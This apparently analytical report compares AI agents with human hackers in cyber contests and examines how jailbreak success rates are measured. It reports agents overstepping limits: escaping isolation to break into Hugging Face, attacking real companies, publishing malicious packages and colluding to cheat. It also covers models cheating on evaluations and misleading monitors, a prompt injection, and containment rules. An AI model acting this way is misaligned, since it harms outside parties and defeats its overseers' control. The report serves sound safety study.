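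The ranks are not comparable across contests. Nearly 4,000 of the PicoCTF teams solved nothing, while every student team in the national final had qualified through a regional contest, so finishing seventh of 11 in the final may be the more impressive result.

Between the 2025 and 2026 regionals, Claude rose only from sixth to fifth, but this probably understates its progress. In 2026, Anthropic gave each student team $100 of Claude usage, and the attackers had AI tools as well, so Claude could have improved a great deal without moving up. The contest therefore compared AI agents working mostly alone with students who could also ask an AI for help. Access to Claude also created a new risk for the students. According to qweary, one attacker got into every blue team's router, reached the machines that held the teams' Claude access keys and used the keys to read their conversations with Claude.

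In April 2026, an AI team beat four of the country's best student teams at a contest that tests adaptive reasoning and resilience. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had called both qualities "uniquely human, for now" in December 2025.

### How even were the contests?

Claude had some advantages over the students. In the 2025 qualifier, where it came 10th, the red team attacked it less aggressively than it attacked the human teams, so its score may overstate its skill as a defender. Anthropic also says that Claude didn't have to defend equipment such as security cameras in the 2025 regional, because the company couldn't reproduce the students' set-up. In the 2026 regional, Claude didn't have to defend a camera, a thermal printer or the control panel of a simulated power plant. The students had a lot of trouble with the panel, as attackers repeatedly set off its lights and sirens.

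Targeting was probably uneven in the national final too. In *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (2026), qweary says that two to four attackers worked on each team. Cowen and Anderson worked as a pair, while the UT San Antonio team, which finished one place above Claude, faced four people, including qweary, who used two copies of an AI attack tool. UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026) describes how its students lost their main identity systems and had to rebuild them while business requests kept arriving. The red team had also planted malware on every team's network. When it went off, qweary says, only UT San Antonio's services stayed up, so Claude's presumably went down.

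The difference in team size is harder to judge. Thirty-two agents are copies of the same model and may all miss the same thing, so they are not equivalent to 32 people. They are also much easier to add than trained students. A comparison at equal cost would be more useful to a company deciding whom to hire, but these contests ignored cost when ranking teams.

Claude's results depended in small ways on the people running it. In the 2025 qualifier, Anthropic's researchers accidentally gave Claude an outdated tool for running commands, which held it back. In the AI vs Human contest, the researcher responsible was moving house and started Claude 32 minutes late. Claude placed 30th, and Anthropic calculates that it would have placed 22nd if it had started on time.

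Safeguards caused some of the AI systems' disadvantages. At the national final, AI agents working for the red team repeatedly refused to attack a simulated water treatment plant, and Anthropic flagged qweary's account for a possible breach of its terms. The attackers would probably have done more damage with an unrestricted model, so the result may overstate how well all the defenders, including Claude, performed.

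Each contest was also run only once. A team's place can depend on which attackers it drew and on a single outage, so Claude might not come seventh if the event were repeated. Stronger models have since replaced the ones that competed. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* names Sonnet 3.7 as Anthropic's most advanced model when the researcher entered several of the 2025 contests. These results are therefore a poor guide to how current models would do.

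### Failures that fixed tasks had not shown

In the 2025 regional, Claude could never log in to one server because the server played an animation of an aquarium to everyone who connected. The text-drawn fish filled Claude's context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. The system then passed a summary to a fresh copy of Claude, and the goal of logging in was lost in the handover. The researcher told Axios that a person would simply press Control-C to stop the animation.

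Long contests caused another problem. Claude kept notes on its progress and repeatedly summarised them to keep working beyond the limits of its context window. This usually worked, but in a qualifier it eventually drifted into what Anthropic calls "quasi-philosophical rumination" and stopped doing useful work. Anthropic does not fully understand why. A one-hour task would be unlikely to reveal this, but a longer fixed test could.

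One failure in the 2026 regional arose from an exchange between the two sides. The organisers asked each team to print a message, and Claude taunted the attackers, boasting "I do not sleep" and wrongly claiming to have found their main server. The red team replied that Claude should look more carefully at its own services and files. Shortly afterwards, another attacker took down Claude's router. When the connection returned, Claude started restoring services, then began switching them off, apparently believing that attackers had tampered with them. Claude took a long time to recover.

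The attackers' reply was a kind of prompt injection, because it came through a channel Claude treated as trustworthy. But qweary cannot be sure that the reply caused the shutdown, since the router failed at nearly the same time. Test designers could now put a similar message in a fixed benchmark, but they would have had less reason to think of it before an attacker read Claude's boast and answered it.

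Claude also scanned the red team's servers, which the rules forbid, and the organisers had to speak to its team. In the national final, Dan Borges, a security engineer on the attacking side, told his agents to put malicious software on several dozen machines in the contest network. One agent mistakenly began installing it on Borges's own laptop to learn what the software could do. A CTF program that checks only for a correct flag would not have detected this, because an agent can damage its operator's computer and still find the flag.

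AI agents have also taken part in the Locked Shields exercise. Mauno Pihelgas, writing on the software company Dynatrace's community site, describes trials by a joint AI research team at the exercise's final rehearsal in March 2026, where sixteen blue teams faced about 6,000 attacks. The researchers have used the exercise to explore whether agents can sort alerts, add background information and pick out the incidents most likely to interrupt a service. In one experiment, several machines had the same flaw, and the agent on each machine found it separately, at different times. The first agent could have alerted the others, but the agents did not share information. Pihelgas gives no scores, so his account doesn't show whether the agents did better or worse than people.

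### An AI attacker on a university network

The most direct comparison of AI and human attackers took place on a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections and which people were using for their work. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws. They gave the professionals and several AI agents the same instructions, an ordinary student's level of access, and similar virtual machines with standard hacking tools. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work over four days.

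The researchers also built an agent called ARTEMIS. A supervising model keeps a task list and notes, and starts other agents to investigate anything promising. A separate component tries to reproduce each flaw before ARTEMIS reports it. One version ran on GPT-5 and another on a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each version ran once for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten hours.

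A participant's total score was the sum of the severity and complexity scores for each valid flaw. Severity scores ranged from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. The complexity score added the difficulty of finding the flaw to the difficulty of exploiting it. If participants confirmed a flaw without exploiting it, they lost a fifth of the exploitation points instead of gaining them. The researchers chose this system to reward technical skill, whereas ordinary security tests give priority to flaws that are easy to exploit.

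| Participant | Valid reports | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second-best human | 8 of 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring human | 3 of 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

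The version of ARTEMIS that used several models beat nine of the ten professionals, and the GPT-5 version beat five. The multi-model version's high rank does not depend much on the scoring system, because it would have come second on severity alone and third on either complexity or the number of valid flaws.

The paper's summary gives a cost of $18 an hour for some versions of ARTEMIS, compared with $60 for a professional. The cheaper version beat five people, but the version that beat nine cost $59 an hour. That version could still be cheaper than a professional in practice, since it works through the night and needs no recruitment, but someone has to check its reports. Two of its 11 reports were false, as were five of the GPT-5 version's, while eight of the ten people made no false reports. In one case, ARTEMIS wrongly reported a successful login with a default password. The server had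 returned a code that normally means success, but was redirecting ARTEMIS to the login page.

The AI and the people also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control some Windows machines through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS struggled with the interface, reported some minor faults in the same product and moved on. But it broke into an old server that none of the professionals managed to break into. Their web browsers refused to open the server's page, while ARTEMIS didn't need a browser. The researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They conclude that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising where a flaw might be than exploiting it.

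The university network also revealed differences between agents that fixed tasks had not. On the Cybench hacking tasks, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a simpler agent, and Lin and colleagues attributed the gap to chance. On the network, it scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. One run of each is weak evidence, but CyAgent probably scored lower because it stopped after just under two hours, when there was far more to find. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes. The ability to stay productive for ten hours matters little on fixed tasks, where an agent can stop once it has found the single flag. Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused to take part, although ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without a refusal.

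The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. In a real attack, investigating several machines at once might have exposed the AI. The best human had also studied the network from outside before the timed test began. The researchers say that ten people and one run per AI version are too small a sample for meaningful statistical tests.

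### Contests with fixed tasks

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and sells security training, has much larger samples, but its contests consist of fixed tasks. Its report *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* covers its 2026 contest for company security teams. Fifty-four teams registered 93 accounts for AI agents, which made up 2.7% of all accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had an agent, but only 16 of the next 75 did. Strong teams may have been quicker to adopt agents, so this doesn't show that agents made teams better. The results are also weak evidence about how AI performs against people, because the agents were working for human teams, and some people on the other teams probably used chatbots without registering an account for them.

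Hack The Box made a more direct comparison in November 2025, in a contest called NeuroGrid. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 AI teams with 958 human teams that tried the same 36 challenges. Its headline finding is that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams. The company got this figure by averaging the ratios for each challenge, so challenges that few humans solved can raise it a great deal. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

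Reports of the same contest differ on speed. The company's briefing says that, among all teams that solved anything, AI teams were 43% faster, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were slightly slower on average. Both report that the best AI teams were several times faster than the best human teams.

People supervised the "AI teams", and it is unclear how much they helped. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an agent that finished fifth in the AI competition. Its owner solved no challenges by hand, but restarted agents that had stopped and encouraged them to try something new when they gave up. This help may matter because giving up early also held back several agents on the university network.

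AI systems also don't always find the same tasks hard as people do. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude usually failed where human teams failed. But *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested 12 combinations of agent and model on new tasks from a live contest and found that some tasks were easy for people and hard for agents, or the reverse. The best combination would have ranked second among the top ten human teams, for $96.32 in model fees. Agents had particular trouble with tasks that required a lot of interaction with the environment, which a live network demands all the time. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes a similar weakness in an earlier contest, where many tasks required agents to interact with outside machines and the best agent solved only 20 of 62.

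Even fixed tasks can be hard for AI when the opposition is strong. In July 2026, an AI entrant came 18th in the general division of the final of Codegate, an international hacking contest in Seoul that CTFtime (2026) lists as a contest of separate tasks. Its opponents also used AI, and 유 (2026) reports in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* that skill at combining several AI models decided the winner.

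## How can a live exercise mislead, or harm outsiders?

In the contests described so far, AI agents attacked systems whose owners had agreed to the test. In 2026, models from several developers also broke into other systems without the owners' consent. The best-documented cases arose from fixed hacking tasks and simulated networks, not from matches against live opponents. But live exercises carry the same risk because they also give capable attackers realistic targets and many hours to work. Realism can also make results misleading, since an agent may cheat or treat everything it meets as part of a game.

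### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. According to OpenAI, the agents had no direct internet access, and the company had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

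The agents found previously unknown flaws in a shared service that supplied their software packages, and used them to get onto the internet from 8 July. They found exposed login details there, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets.

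OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart, but METR, an independent AI evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through the package service and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that recognised the attack as out of scope but joined to help the group cheat. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. METR's investigators had six days on site and far too many records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. They could not rule out that the model had misled them.

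OpenAI judged the behaviour misaligned but called the circumstances an outlier. It blamed impossible tasks, the models' persistence and messages from other agents. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, and the company disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. In all four, a model was working on a CTF task built by Irregular, the testing company. The prompt described a simulation with no internet access but didn't say which systems the model could attack. Because of a faulty set-up, the model did have internet access.

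| Model | What went wrong in the task | What the model did | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information | Less worrying, because it tried eight times to stop |
| Opus 4.7 | It could not find the flag, and a real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Attacked the company in four runs, downloading users' data and deleting an account in one of them | Reckless, because it knew the company was real and assumed it had permission |
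| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into a neighbouring system, then stopped when it recognised a real company | Biased reasoning, but some concern about real effects |
| Mythos 5 | Its plan required a public software library, and it could reach the real one | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The most serious case |

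Anthropic first called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had largely taken at face value the models' written reasoning, which often described the internet as simulated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It found no sign that the models had goals of their own or tried to hide what they did.

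Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real. It tried to find money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account, and Anthropic thinks a person would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise. Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but then concluded that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged 79% of it to be from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 clearly wrote that the systems were real at only 1% of its steps.

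### Incidents at AISI, Meta and Google

AISI deliberately gave agents internet access in its tests so they could download tools, but it hadn't told them to leave real people alone. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs on two simulated networks in July 2026. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet (17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol). In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

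AISI found no resulting harm. It accepted that its own choices had helped cause the incident, including faulty prompts that made some agents think the task had no permitted solution. But in some runs, agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed, so AISI doesn't think the faulty prompts fully explain what happened.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta AI model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

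### What the break-ins revealed

Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a hacking task that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. It has since built one on a simulated internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate how often the models would act this way in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Still, once evaluators know what to look for, a contained test can reproduce much of what happened.

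A simulation cannot settle whether a model would do the same to a real target. In every harmful run, the model had said, correctly, that at least part of its surroundings was fake. The real incidents involved real targets, so they don't have this limitation. They also showed how outsiders responded, which a simulation's designers can only guess. Two of the companies that Claude attacked had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, while an alert volunteer stopped AISI's agent.

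A simplified version of an attack can miss the problem. Anthropic built a replica of the Hugging Face attack, and none of the eight regular Claude models it tested carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that the company had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked in 38% of runs. The replica didn't test OpenAI's models and left out the large group of agents recruiting one another, so the regular models' results are weak evidence of what such a group would do.

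Even without such a crowd, dangerous behaviour can be rare. In its first search, Anthropic checked 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had attacked real organisations. A check of a few hundred runs would probably have found none, unless it happened to recreate the right conditions.

### Rules for containing a test

Most of the new rules concern network isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to use a sealed environment connected only to the model, and to check it before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, to find any gaps first. OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment with no direct internet access, which shows why one barrier isn't enough. OpenAI now puts two independent layers of network controls around its riskiest tests.

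Isolation makes a test less realistic, because a criminal's agent could download whatever it needed. AISI plans to allow internet access only when there is a good reason, and to control which parts of the internet an agent can reach.

Organisers also need to agree on the scope of the test and state it as an instruction. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second statement is false, it gives the model a reason to treat the real internet as fake. When Anthropic replayed part of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model went on to interact with the real company's site about 69% of the time. The rate fell to 23% when the site displayed a warning against unauthorised access, and to zero when the operator explicitly prohibited it.

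A model can become less likely to follow an instruction as it keeps working. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the scope was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Giving a model a solvable task and a way to give up also helps keep it within scope. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of losing its target.

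Monitoring has to happen during the run. AISI's general security system detected unusual data leaving its network only after the agents had been acting out of scope for three days, since 25 July. A model's explanations can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's claims to be in a simulation, but only about 1% when it could. A monitor that judges actions separately from the model's explanations is therefore safer.

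Someone must also have the authority to stop the test and be willing to use it. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff followed an alert and found agents exchanging messages and probing the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause a test if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. AISI responded faster, ending every run within an hour of its alert.

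### When agents cheat

An agent can make an exercise's result misleading by cheating, even if it never interacts with outsiders. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach a goal by a shortcut the task was not meant to permit. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used an automated monitor to look for cheating in hacking tasks given to models including GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to cheat, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs.

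Common ways of cheating included searching online for solutions and attacking machines that were not the target. AISI regards its cheating rates as minimums because the monitor may have missed some attempts. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model capability, which suggests that training methods affect it more than capability does.

The 14.1% refers to attempts to cheat, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5.4's score was 14.1% too high. Cheating raises a score only when it works and nobody notices. AISI has people check the records for all its published capability results, and as far as it knows, none includes a successful cheat. This checking takes time and doesn't always make a test's results usable. For example, AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

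Evaluators need to check what a model did rather than rely on its own account. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often left it out of their written reasoning. In one task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model used an outside server to try to reach AISI's own evaluation system. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

ExploitGym shows how easily an automatic score can go wrong. Within hours of making contact, OpenAI's agents had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They didn't just submit the flags, because they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR understands that OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

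ExploitGym also estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve as intended, yet models have produced a correct answer at least once for 78% of the tasks. Either the estimate is too high or models found some of those answers in ways the designers didn't intend.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than usual, as if it were being watched, or worse, as if nothing real were at stake. So a test can make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is. This matters most when evaluators want to know how a model tends to behave. A test of hacking skill can still be valid if the model detects that it is a test, as long as it uses its full ability.

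Anthropic tested how much this suspicion mattered by replaying the moment when Mythos 5 decided to publish its package. When the researchers added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead with publishing in about 45% of replays either way. It stopped publishing to the public internet only when it was told unmistakably that it had reached it. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead. Its claim to be in a simulation therefore explains only part of its behaviour. However, the replays began partway through the run, so the model may have been continuing a plan it had already chosen.

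Making an exercise more realistic can remove obvious signs that it is simulated, such as messages from supposed colleagues that read as if an AI wrote them. But a model can still take convincing details as evidence of a well-made simulation, because designers of simulated networks try to make them look real. Mythos 5 found many real websites and concluded that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". Anthropic suspects models lean towards this conclusion because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

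Greater realism may therefore reduce suspicion in one model and only hide it in another, so a model that stops mentioning a test may still suspect one. Evaluators learn more by changing the evidence the model sees and checking whether its actions change, as Anthropic did. Opus 4.7's actions changed greatly when it saw evidence that it lacked permission, but hardly at all when it saw evidence that the company was real.

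### Organisers' errors and incentives

Organisers' mistakes can raise or lower scores. An impossible task lowers the score of a model that follows the rules, while the router error in Zero Energy gave the models an easier start. These errors are hard to notice from the score alone, because either result looks like a measure of the model's skill.

Evaluators also switch off safeguards, as AISI did for Zero Energy, which can greatly change the results. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, models were over 100 times less likely to break into outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks when they had the instructions and supporting software OpenAI uses in its products.

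Safeguards can also hold back a defender. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to fight the intrusion with a leading US model, but the model's limits on hacking hindered this work. The company then turned to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. An exercise that removed the safeguards on both sides would not have revealed this problem.

AI companies may also gain from a dramatic result, because they sell these models for security work, where a reputation for powerful hacking can attract customers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst, Chirag Mehta, who mocked Anthropic's announcement as a boast that it had outdone OpenAI. His joke isn't evidence of a motive, and Anthropic could have kept quiet about break-ins that the victims it reached had not detected. Prizes can distort results too, as when contestants in Gray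 Swan's first contest fooled the judges instead of the agents.

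## When can results from two exercises be compared?

Attack success rates from two exercises are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and measure it accurately. Many published comparisons don't meet these conditions, because a rate can be calculated per attempt, per request or per model, and evaluators allow different numbers of tries and use different judges. Changing only the number of tries or the judge can reverse a ranking.

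### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use a medical trial to explain the problem. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. Doctors use each figure to estimate survival in a larger population of future patients. If the 65% measures survival after two years and the 40% measures survival after three, the comparison is unfair however many patients took part.

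An attack success rate is also an estimate. The quantity behind it, which the paper calls the attack success probability, depends on a threat model with three parts:

- a success criterion, *s*, which defines the replies that count as harmful
- a distribution of goals, *D*, which covers the harmful requests the evaluator cares about
- conditions, *C*, such as the attacker's resources and information.

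If *P* is a random request from *D* and *L(P)* is the system's reply, the probability of success on one try is α = Pr[*s*(*L(P)*) = 1]. Evaluators can only approximate α, using a finite list of requests in place of *D* and a human or program as judge in place of *s*. They also need a rule for combining several replies to the same request. If they count a request as broken when any of 100 replies is harmful, the resulting rate estimates the probability of at least one success in 100 tries, not α.

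The paper sets two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the rates must measure those probabilities accurately (measurement validity). The tests don't have to be identical. To compare toxic speech in English and French, evaluators need different prompts but the same definition of toxic speech. Live exercises can therefore be compared even though attackers never send the same messages twice. Repeating an identical test isn't always enough, because a developer may have trained the newer model on it.

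The paper's main example is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported that a method called Generation Exploitation broke a Llama 2 model on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for GCG, an older gradient attack. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. It used 49 settings and collected eight replies with each, so it had 392 chances per request, while GCG had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but these two rates don't establish that. A fairer test would give GCG 392 chances too.

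Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much the extra tries mattered by collecting 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random.

Suppose, for example, that a model with little randomness always complies with 20 of the 100 requests and always refuses the other 80. Its rate stays at 20% however many times each request is repeated. A more random model might comply with each request 20% of the time. Its rate for a single reply is also 20%, but after 49 tries nearly every request will have succeeded at least once.

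Chouldechova's team also re-examined a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues, which gave each jailbreak about 50 tries per request but sent the plain requests only once. The team sent the plain requests to one of the same models 50 times each, with very random sampling, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. On that model, the best jailbreak had scored 88%, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness may have come from the extra tries.

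### How the number of tries changes the rate

If every try has the same chance of success, *p*, and no try affects another, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attacker with a 2% chance per try therefore has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
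| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

Two exercises could therefore report 5% and 99% for equally secure systems because one allowed ten tries and the other 1,000.

The same data can also produce very different success rates. In Gray Swan's second contest, about 3% of attempts succeeded, but attackers broke 100% of the models.

Real attempts rarely fit the formula. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in that contest succeeded 0.5% of the time. If attackers had spread their attempts evenly, each scenario would have received about 500, and the formula would predict at least one success in about 34 of the 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded in 13. Some scenarios were probably much easier than others, and people could reuse an attack once it had worked.

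When difficulty varies like this, the average chance per try overstates what repetition can achieve. Suppose half the requests have a 4% chance of success per try and the other half never succeed. The average is 2%, but 100 tries will break only 49% of the requests, not the 87% expected if every request had a 2% chance. Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies each refusal may have a much better chance on the hundredth try than on the first. Evaluators therefore have to measure the result for 100 tries, since they can't safely calculate it from the result for one.

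Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested a small Llama 2 model on 50 plainly worded harmful requests. The model gave no harmful replies when they sent each request once. When they sent each request 100 times, a judge model found at least one harmful reply to half of the requests.

They also showed that changing the number of tries each attack gets can reverse a ranking. They compared rewriting, a jailbreak that repeatedly rephrases a request, with DeepInception, which hides the request in layers of fiction. With up to 25 tries per request for rewriting and one for DeepInception, rewriting had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. With up to five tries each, DeepInception led 66% to 16%. For the second comparison, the researchers also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal. They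 ran each version only once.

Budgets also affect results when AI is the attacker, as the tests on The Last Ones showed. AISI reports that raising the computing limit also changed how fast the best models appeared to be improving.

### Judges that disagree

Nguyen and colleagues scored eight jailbreaks with three automated methods. One jailbreak translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% using a program that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, 62.7% using a trained classifier, and 2.7% using a language model that checked for specific and convincing help. It ranked first of the eight under the first two methods and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

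Using the same judge in both exercises doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a judge can make different errors on different systems. If the true success rate is α, and the judge catches a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures, the expected reported success rate is *t*α + *f*(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that attackers break half the time, and a judge that is right about each of them 80% of the time. The judge could still report a success rate of 60% for one system, with *t* = 90% and *f* = 30%, and 46% for the other, with *t* = 76% and *f* = 16%.

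The *AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research non-profit FAR.AI, is one of the few jailbreak studies that report a judge's errors separately for each model. Its automated judges missed 24.7% of real jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3, so these errors should hardly affect a comparison of the two models. But the judges missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology and only 11.4% in cybersecurity, which would make safeguards in biology look better than they are.

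People may also disagree about what counts as a success. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch, but Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic later published a draft framework for rating jailbreak severity. According to SecurityBrief UK, it has five levels and four measures, including how much capability an attacker gains. Such ratings could make successes easier to compare, but only if different evaluators apply them consistently.

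### Goals, access and tools

An attack success rate also depends on what the attackers asked for. Chu's study included ten "political activities" requests that a model was not supposed to answer under OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Another category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers such requests gets a high rate without doing anything dangerous. A higher rate for one topic than for another may only mean that its requests were milder.

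Some exercises look for a different attack on each request, while others look for one attack that works on many requests, so their results can differ and both be true. Franco's automated attacker, which could write a new prompt for every request, got harmful replies from Opus 4.8 to some of them. FAR.AI, which defines a universal jailbreak as one attack that works on more than 75% of the requests in a field, found none for the same model.

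Attackers' access can differ just as much. GPT-5.6 Sol also withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. Yet AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing up to the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. AISI had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning some inside information or access that ordinary users lack. FAR.AI used the public interface and did not adapt its attacks to the model's replies. It also tested the released model, while AISI's rounds included earlier versions.

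Better instructions and software can raise an AI attacker's score without any change to the model. For the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), researchers spent two weeks improving the instructions and software around one model. Its success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by 9.8 percentage points, and it needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a success rate of 25%. So two evaluators could get different results from the same model because one had prepared it better.

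Test conditions are easier to keep constant when one organisation runs the same test on two systems. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of progress against those jailbreaks, provided that OpenAI didn't train Astra on them. It doesn't show how Astra compares with another company's model tested on a different set.

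### Who attacked, and what they stood to gain

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) shows how much attackers' skill can vary within one contest. In September 2025, HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a ten-day event with 11 challenges in which players had to trick AI systems into revealing data or making bad decisions. Of the 217 active players, 98.2% solved the first challenge and 34.1% solved the last, which required them to get past several access controls and extract private performance reviews.

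The 98.2% success rate on the first challenge is high partly because the study counts players as active only if they solved something. Among all 504 people who registered, 42.3% solved the first challenge and 14.7% solved the last. Among the 170 who started the last challenge, 43.5% solved it. The last challenge's success rate is therefore 15%, 34% or 44%, depending on whether the attackers are everyone who registered, only active players, or only those who started that challenge.

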